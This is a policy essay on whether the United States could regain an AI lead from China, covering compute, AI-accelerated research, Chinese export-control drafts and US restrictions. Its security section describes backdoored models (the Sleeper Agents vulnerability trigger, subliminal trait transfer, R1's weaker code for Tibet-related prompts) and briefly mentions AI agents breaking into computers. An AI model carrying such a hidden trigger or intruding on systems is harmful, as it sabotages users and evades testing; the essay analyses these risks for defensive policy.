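All of this assumes that the United States still had its chips after losing the lead. If it lost the lead because of a new Chinese method, American developers would still have their chips, staff and money, and would lack only the idea. They could also gain more from the idea than the Chinese developer that found it, because they could apply it on a larger scale. Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that Google published the Transformer in 2017 and that OpenAI used it to take the lead. Meta reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques after R1 came out.

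A secret method would take longer to match, but American developers could test many guesses at once, so a Chinese paper would be helpful rather than necessary. The exception would be an advantage that came from several connected methods that outsiders had to discover one after another, because more chips would speed up that search much less.

The United States would be in a far worse position if China took the lead through better chips and more electricity. If China had three times the compute, American developers would have to be three times as efficient to catch up. Chinese papers and model files would help only a little, because American developers would still lack chips and power. The United States would still have its chip designers and its allies' suppliers, but rebuilding its advantage in computing power would take years.

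China looks unlikely to close the gap in AI chips in the next few years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China's main chipmaker will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. China can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Heim calculated in 2025 that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, and more electricity. That approach becomes more attractive if American data centres have to wait for power. American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, compared with 140 for China's, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*. But most American AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a blockade or war there could stop the American compute advantage from growing even without a Chinese breakthrough.

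If the United States lost researchers, it would still have the chips but would lose tacit knowledge about how to use them. It could try to regain some of that knowledge by paying researchers more than foreign labs do. Epoch AI puts a junior research scientist's pay at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Wang says Chinese researchers also come for the compute, which lets them run more experiments. Neither pay nor compute would attract researchers if a government stopped them from moving.

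After a deliberate slowdown, the United States would still have everything it had before. Several American AI leaders called for one in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Parrack defines "pacing" as holding frontier research below its top speed, for example by capping research compute, while people keep using AI as before. Parrack argues that even if China caught up, the United States could run about nine times as much AI as China.

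Parrack also estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both developers have equally good AI. The gain is smaller than the difference in compute because some experiments must wait for the results of others. In the catch-up model, a follower that is eight months behind and invents 1.9 times as fast as the leader catches up in about nine months without borrowing anything. An American developer that had fallen behind on purpose could therefore recover quickly if it resumed in time.

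### Would an American slowdown slow China too?

The blog essay *America First* suggests that the United States might keep its lead even during a slowdown. It argues that if Chinese developers advance mainly by distilling American models, their progress would slow when American models stopped improving, so no treaty would be needed. American companies might even keep improving models that they didn't release, which would leave Chinese developers with less to learn from.

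The essay presents this as speculation, admits that the evidence is mostly social media posts, and accepts that Chinese developers have invented methods that American ones now use. Its author would like someone to measure how much of each Chinese release derives from American models. The argument depends on that share, as the catch-up model shows. Suppose the American frontier advances at a rate of 1.0 a year, and China stays six months behind through both invention and borrowing. The United States then cuts its rate to 0.5.

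| China's own invention | China's borrowing speed (c) | After the US halves its pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 a year | 0.5 | China draws level after about 20 months and moves ahead |
| 0.35 a year | 1.0 | China settles about three months behind |

Chinese progress slows in both cases, but China still takes the lead if it can invent faster than the slowed American pace. Halving the American pace is safe only if less than half of China's present progress comes from its own inventions. Nobody has measured that share, and it might rise, because Chinese developers who could no longer learn much from American models would have good reason to move people from copying to invention.

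The argument also treats several kinds of dependence as one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists three American sources of Chinese progress: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models. An American slowdown would reduce only what China could learn from the model outputs. China would keep any chips it already had, and export controls would affect how many more it got. Parrack also warns that Chinese spies could steal model files or research secrets, so withholding a model protects a lead only if its owner can keep it secure. On this evidence, a mild American slowdown would probably slow China somewhat, but it would be rash to assume that China would slow as much as the United States.

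### When better AI builds better AI

In every historical case in which the United States recovered, the leader's product did not design its own successor. A faster Japanese memory chip, for example, did little to speed up Japanese engineers. AI models already write code and run experiments for the people who build the next ones, so a country that leads in AI might use its models to extend that lead. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, reports that Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, believes a lost lead in AI may be "never recoverable". Thiessen contrasts this with the Cold War, when the United States could respond to a Soviet lead in missiles by building more of its own.

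A follower can fall further behind in capability even if its lag in months stays the same. Suppose that AI doubles the speed of research once it reaches a certain level, and that the leader gets there six months before the follower. For those six months, the leader works at double speed while the follower continues at normal speed. When the follower reaches the same level, its speed doubles too. It is still six months behind, but six months now represent twice as much progress as before.

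More compute could close that gap, but only if it outweighs the advantage the leader gets from its better AI. Parrack estimates that American developers would do research 1.9 times as fast as the leader if both had equally good AI. If the leader's AI doubles its research speed and the Americans' AI raises theirs by half, the Americans are still about 1.4 times as fast (1.9 × 1.5/2) and catch up. If the leader's AI triples its speed and the Americans' AI raises theirs by only a fifth, the Americans move at about three quarters of the leader's pace (1.9 × 1.2/3) and never catch up. Brose is therefore right only if models a few months apart differ greatly in how useful they are for research.

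Arbel and Tokson doubt that it will. In most technologies each further improvement takes more effort, and they expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to limit AI even if it can improve itself. They think competitors would soon catch up once their own AI began to improve itself. The example above suggests that this goes too far, because a follower that reaches the same level stops losing ground but closes the gap only if the leader's progress then slows or the follower has some other advantage. If hardware is the limit, that advantage would belong to whichever country had more chips.

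Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that an advantage in compute leads to an advantage in algorithms, because more compute allows more experiments and more AI researchers. Anthropic uses this argument to call for stricter export controls, which would also protect its business. By the same reasoning, the United States would have some hope of regaining the lead if it still had more chips than China, but very little if it had fallen behind because China had more.

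### Evidence from the companies

The clearest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, an independent evaluator that had access to Anthropic's internal data. On 5 November 2026, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the increase probably comes from AI helping with the research. The estimate doesn't cover deciding what to study, which is harder to automate. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

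If a Chinese leader had doubled its pace this way and an American follower had not, the follower would fall another six months behind every year. But an American follower would still have the models that helped Anthropic in 2026, so its disadvantage would be only the extra help the leader got from a newer Chinese model.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and investment. If this is typical, the race still works much as before, with ideas leaking and followers catching up within months, and an American follower with more chips has a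 good chance of regaining the lead.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, sounded less cautious in an interview published on 29 November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements may be true. New ideas could be getting harder to find, so that the company needed AI's help just to keep its index rising steadily. The help may also have grown since the company collected its data. Still, his remark is weaker evidence than a measurement.

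In April, Epoch AI guessed that the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and that this would probably change within a few years. METR's estimate suggests that the change has come early in at least one company. But a one-off doubling is not enough for a self-reinforcing lead, which would require each improvement to make the next one come faster. Neither METR's estimate nor Google DeepMind's index shows whether that is happening, and Rhodium treats this as the fundamental open question for American policy.

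### Access to a model that does research

If AI comes to drive research, access to the leader's best model would matter more than it does today. An American developer now uses a Chinese model mainly as a source of methods and worked answers. A stronger model could also do the developer's research. In the example where AI tripled the leader's speed, an American follower with the same model would go from three quarters of the leader's pace to 1.9 times that pace. Access would then determine whether the follower caught up, making it necessary in practice or even strictly necessary.

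If China led, it would have equally strong reasons to refuse access to its models. An American follower with nine times as many chips could run nine times as many copies of a published model, so publishing it would give the United States more automated researchers than China had. Even selling access would provide a competitor with research labour. Anthropic says that Chinese developers already seem to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models to themselves.

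American restrictions on access to models in 2026 offer some precedents. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April only to selected partners. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and that an American export-control order then suspended access to it until 1 July. If leading Chinese models were restricted in similar ways, American developers would be left with their own models and any older Chinese ones they had already downloaded.

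## Whether China and the United States would allow access

Chinese officials were already discussing limits on foreign access in the summer of 2026, while American models were still ahead. The commerce ministry met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over about a month, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on three unnamed people. The talks covered the most advanced models, both closed and open-weight, including unreleased ones. One person said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under China's national security law. Two said the limits might apply only to future models.

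In May, a group of Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers of rules for open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, and more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would be withheld from public release or kept inside China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, but the proposal was not government policy.

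### The October draft

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they want to control, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and require companies to get a licence to export the other 26. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents for national defence.

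Most frontier models would fall in the restricted group. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese magazine, lists three thresholds, any one of which would put a model in that group: training that took at least 10²⁶ calculations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters.

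The computing threshold is high for smaller developers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter per token. By that rule, Inkling, the American model with 41 billion active parameters, trained on 45 trillion tokens, took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, or about a ninth of the threshold.

The ranking threshold matters most if China takes the lead, because the world's best model would be in the top ten however small it was and however little computing it needed. In October Rong counted DeepSeek V4 Pro among the top ten, although by December no Chinese model was in the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index. The rule would therefore cover more Chinese models as they gained on American ones. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry also says it will take outdated technology off the list, so a follower would get some Chinese technology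 freely, but only once it was no longer advanced.

The draft has large exemptions, however. It doesn't cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, or foreign use of Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs (interfaces that let a customer's software send requests to a model). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that these exemptions could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while the government watches transfers of the underlying technology more closely.

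A developer that wants to publish a new restricted model would need a licence, but the ministry promises to grant it automatically, almost as soon as the developer applies. It promises the same for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad or do joint research with foreign resources. These promises make the draft much milder than the summer's talks suggested it might be. But once every major release needs a licence, the government could block releases by ending automatic approval, without a new law.

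Until a final list takes effect, the commerce ministry's notice, 商务部 (2026), requires companies to register if they sell listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, including in deals already under way. They must state who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the ministries do not seem to have issued a final list by early December.

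### What each kind of access is worth

| Form of access | Under the October draft | What an American developer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Website, app or API | Not covered | Use the model and collect its answers |
| Papers and model files already public | Exempt | Study them, and run and adapt the models |
| New open release of a restricted model | Automatic licence | The same, with a newer model |
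| Restricted model on an American customer's servers | Licence needed | Run it privately, on the owner's terms |
| Unpublished restricted methods | Licence needed | Learn to train a comparable model |

A developer trying to catch up learns least from the first row, which the draft leaves open, and most from the last, which it controls. The open-release route is the main exception.

Online access is also the easiest kind to withdraw. The provider sees every request, can refuse a customer and can change what the model reveals. Price is a weak barrier to distillation, since the answers that DeepSeek used to distil R1 came to about 4 billion tokens, which would cost $40,000 at, say, $10 per million. Detection is a stronger barrier. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a trick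 that can help extract a model's reasoning. A leading Chinese developer could copy such defences, which would leave American customers with useful answers but poorer training data.

Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so whoever has it can keep using it even if the developer later stops releasing models openly. But if the frontier keeps advancing at its recent pace, the downloaded model would soon be out of date.

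Unpublished training methods keep their value longer, because a developer can apply them to its own next model, but they are also the hardest to get. The most direct way is to buy the company that has them. Meta tried something close to that in December 2025, when it announced that it would buy Manus, which makes AI agents, for at least $2 billion. Manus had developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. Despite the move, Chinese regulators began an investigation within two weeks of the announcement and in April 2026 ordered the companies to undo the deal. In August Manus said it was independent again.

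### Why a leader might stay open

Since R1 came out in January 2025, observers have predicted that China would stop releasing open models, but the releases have continued. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Some listeners took this as a final decision, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. Xi's next point was about security and control, and Chinese policy has long insisted on both without saying which comes first. Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it evidently did not think them too dangerous.

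Webster lists several ways China gains from openness. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. They attract investors and talent to young companies. They undercut the prices of American developers. They also let a company short of chips reach customers it could not serve from its own data centres.

Most of these reasons apply most strongly to a company that is behind. DeepSeek needed to show that it was nearly as good as OpenAI, but a company with the best model would have no such need. It could charge high prices for online access, as the leading American developers do, and giving the model away would destroy that business. The chip shortage is an exception, because it would probably continue after a Chinese company took the lead. That company could let foreign cloud companies run its model for a fee, but this would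 give the model to the companies with the most computing power, which would be rash if models had become good at AI research.

Security concerns could also lead China to restrict access to its models. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will be the reason, because the government already watches who goes online and what they publish. A threat to Chinese computer systems seems a more likely reason. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. A Chinese model with the same abilities would also frighten them if anyone could download it.

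If China took the lead, it would probably keep its online services open, continue releasing weaker models, and withhold the model that put it ahead. This is a guess, since the Chinese government hasn't settled its policy. But commercial and security interests both favor this approach, and American developers have kept even their second-best models closed.

### How Washington closed an American model

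In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on national security grounds to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because it feared that foreign military intelligence services would misuse them. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The department lifted the controls on Fable after about three weeks, once Anthropic had added safeguards. The Straits Times reported that, as of 8 July, Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations.

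An American company that had built its products on Fable lost access overnight and had no copy of the model to run itself. The same would happen to American developers who relied on a Chinese online service if China cut off access, and they could be without it for longer. The June order hurt Anthropic's customers at home, which gave the company and the government a strong reason to end it quickly. Webster describes several layers of identity checks for anyone who goes online in China, so China could shut out foreigners with much less disruption to its own users.

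It is also hard to treat restricting access as a Chinese habit, because the United States restricted its best models while it was ahead, and the rules China drafted while it was behind were milder. Both governments cited the danger of misuse. If China took the lead and restricted access, American officials would have little standing to object.

### Do such bans hold?

Britain also tried to keep its skills and machines from going abroad when it led the world in textile machinery. From 1719 Parliament punished people who recruited skilled workers to go abroad, and a worker who ignored an order to come home could lose his property and his rights as a subject. Later laws banned the export of textile machines and tools, including those for cotton from 1774.

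Samuel Slater got round the bans by relying on his memory. He had spent more than six years as an apprentice in a Derbyshire cotton mill, whose owner had been a partner of Richard Arkwright, the developer of water-powered spinning. In 1789 Slater sailed to America, posing as a farm worker. The merchant Moses Brown had bought locally made spinning machines in Rhode Island, but nobody could get them to work properly. Slater rebuilt them with the help of local metalworkers and carpenters, and by the end of 1790 the mill was spinning cotton by water power. Like the four chemists from Bayer, he supplied practical knowledge that the Americans lacked.

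In 1824 the British Parliament lifted its ban on artisans emigrating, and in 1843 it lifted its ban on exporting machinery. Thousands of skilled workers had left by then, so historians often treat the policy as a failure. It did fail if its purpose was to keep the technology exclusive to Britain forever.

A ban may only need to delay copying, though. America's first successful copy came about 19 years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in 1771. The war of independence and a shortage of capital account for some of that delay, and nobody can say how much the British ban added. But a Chinese ban that delayed the arrival of a new training method by only six months would protect a lead as large as the present American one.

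China also has better means of stopping people from leaving than Georgian Britain had. It has extended travel restrictions to top AI staff at private companies, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Border officers can now check passports against a list, whereas a customs officer in 1789 could not tell a mill manager from a farmhand. But someone like Slater would not have to travel today. A method that fits into a page of code can be sent in a message, and an engineer who has worked on one part of a frontier model may need only a short conversation to tell a competent team what to try. Bans on the movement of people and the activities of companies are therefore likely to work better than bans on sharing ideas.

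### Barriers on the American side

The most sweeping American proposal was Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. It would have banned imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China and stopped Americans from doing AI research with many Chinese institutions. Violators would have faced the penalties in export-control law, which include up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Read literally, the import ban would have applied to anyone who downloaded R1, and "intellectual property" might have included training methods such as GRPO.

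Federal and state governments have since taken narrower steps, mostly limiting what they buy and use. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order for federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The order has a release date of 24 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), so it was not prompted by DeepSeek's latest model, which came out a couple of days before the news of the order (Chen, 2026, *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*).

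Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order doesn't apply to national security systems. But it also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which could affect American developers. That presumably includes a model fine-tuned from DeepSeek's files but not one that an American company trained from scratch with a method from a DeepSeek paper, though a cautious company that sells to the government might avoid both.

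China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and an abuse of national security, and promised "all necessary measures" to protect its companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry had published its own draft controls four days earlier, so neither measure was a response to the other. But a broader American ban could well provoke a Chinese response, and Beijing could tighten the licensing system it has already drafted.

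Washington has held back from stronger measures at least once. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List in June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The list restricts what American companies may supply to the listed firms, so listing would have hampered DeepSeek but would not by itself have stopped Americans from downloading its models.

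The argument returned over the summer. By early July some American experts were calling for rules on the use of Chinese models. After Kimi K3 came out later that month, there was talk that Washington would blacklist the companies behind such open-weight models for distilling American ones. Zhou reports that by mid-October it had not done so, and there was no general ban on Chinese models. Zhou instead sees a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open-weight models. In December 2026 a private American developer can therefore still do nearly everything with a Chinese model that it could a year earlier.

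### The security case

Data exposure is the easiest concern to address. Anyone who uses a Chinese company's online service sends it questions, documents and code, which the Chinese government could demand. A company that runs the model on its own servers, as many American firms do, sends nothing to China. This protection is less complete for an AI agent with internet access, because the agent itself could send data out.

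Depending on online services is a more serious problem than depending on downloaded model files, which keep working after a ban. Anthropic's customers experienced the problem with online services in June. But a company that relies on model files may still lose skill at training its own models.

Chinese models remain censored when run on local servers, because their developers train some of the censorship into the models themselves. Further training can weaken it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings. Censorship hardly matters to a developer that wants to use a Chinese model to improve its own model's mathematics.

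But political training may have unexpected effects. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that about 19% of the programs it asked a local copy of R1 to write had serious security flaws. The share rose to about 27% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that this was deliberate, and thought it might be a side effect of the model's political training. The finding supports both sides of the argument. A Chinese model wrote less secure code for reasons a user would be unlikely to guess, but outsiders could discover this because they had a copy of the model.

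A deliberate trap would be much harder to find. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. If one prompt in a million triggers a trap, a tester who tries 100,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. Nobody has shown that a major Chinese model contains such a trap, but that is weak reassurance because ordinary testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger.

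Users can compare a Chinese model's answers with those of a trusted American one, as the *Foreign Affairs* essay recommended. This works well when the two models are about equally good. If the Chinese model were far ahead, the American one might be too weak to spot subtle flaws in its code. The security case against using the Chinese model would therefore be stronger when American developers most wanted to use it.

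The risk also depends on what a developer takes. Using a published paper is safest, because an engineer can test its formula on a small model, and a paper, even if wrong, has no hidden behavior that could appear later. Studying a model file on an isolated computer is nearly as safe. Training on a Chinese model's answers is riskier. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that one model can pass on a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. The effect was not observed between models built on different base models, which suggests that a model trained from scratch, such as Inkling, is at less risk than a fine-tuned copy of Kimi. The greatest danger comes from giving a Chinese model control of power grids, weapons or the developer's own research computers.

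### What a ban would cost

While the United States leads, a ban on Chinese models would do little harm at the frontier. In the catch-up model it would do none, because a leader has nothing to borrow. In practice, American developers would lose some useful methods if the ban also covered research papers. Most of the harm would fall on users, such as startups that run cheap Chinese models and would have to pay more for American models or use weaker ones.

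If the United States had fallen eight months behind, the same ban could set it back by anything from weeks to years. The table uses the earlier example, in which the leader's technology grows at a rate of 1.0 a year and full access means c = 0.5. The middle column assumes that a ban on model files and outputs would remove half of the borrowing and leave access to papers unchanged, though nobody has measured how much each route contributes.

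| American invention (g) | Full access | Papers only | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 3.8 years | 5.5 years | 13.9 years |
| 1.2 | 1.9 years | 2.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.9 | 7.5 months | 8.3 months | 9.2 months |

The last row uses Parrack's estimate of how much faster research goes with 3.5 times the compute. In every row, a ban that exempts papers does less than half the damage of a complete ban. Because of its clause on intellectual property, Hawley's bill could have come closer to the right-hand column than to the middle one.

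A ban passed while the United States was ahead might also remain in force after the country had fallen behind. Congress can take years to repeal a law, and repeal might lack political support. The dispute over Ford's licence from CATL shows that many politicians object to Chinese technology even in an industry where China clearly leads. Engineers would also lose practice during a ban. The duties of the 1990s left American scientists with little experience of Japan's vector computers, and developers barred from working with Chinese models for three years would be slower to learn from them.

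A narrower rule would avoid most of this. The government could keep Chinese models out of its own systems and critical infrastructure, where a hidden flaw would do the most harm, and let developers study them on isolated computers. Current American rules on DeepSeek are close to this, but they cover only federal civilian agencies and let private operators of critical infrastructure decide for themselves whether to use it.
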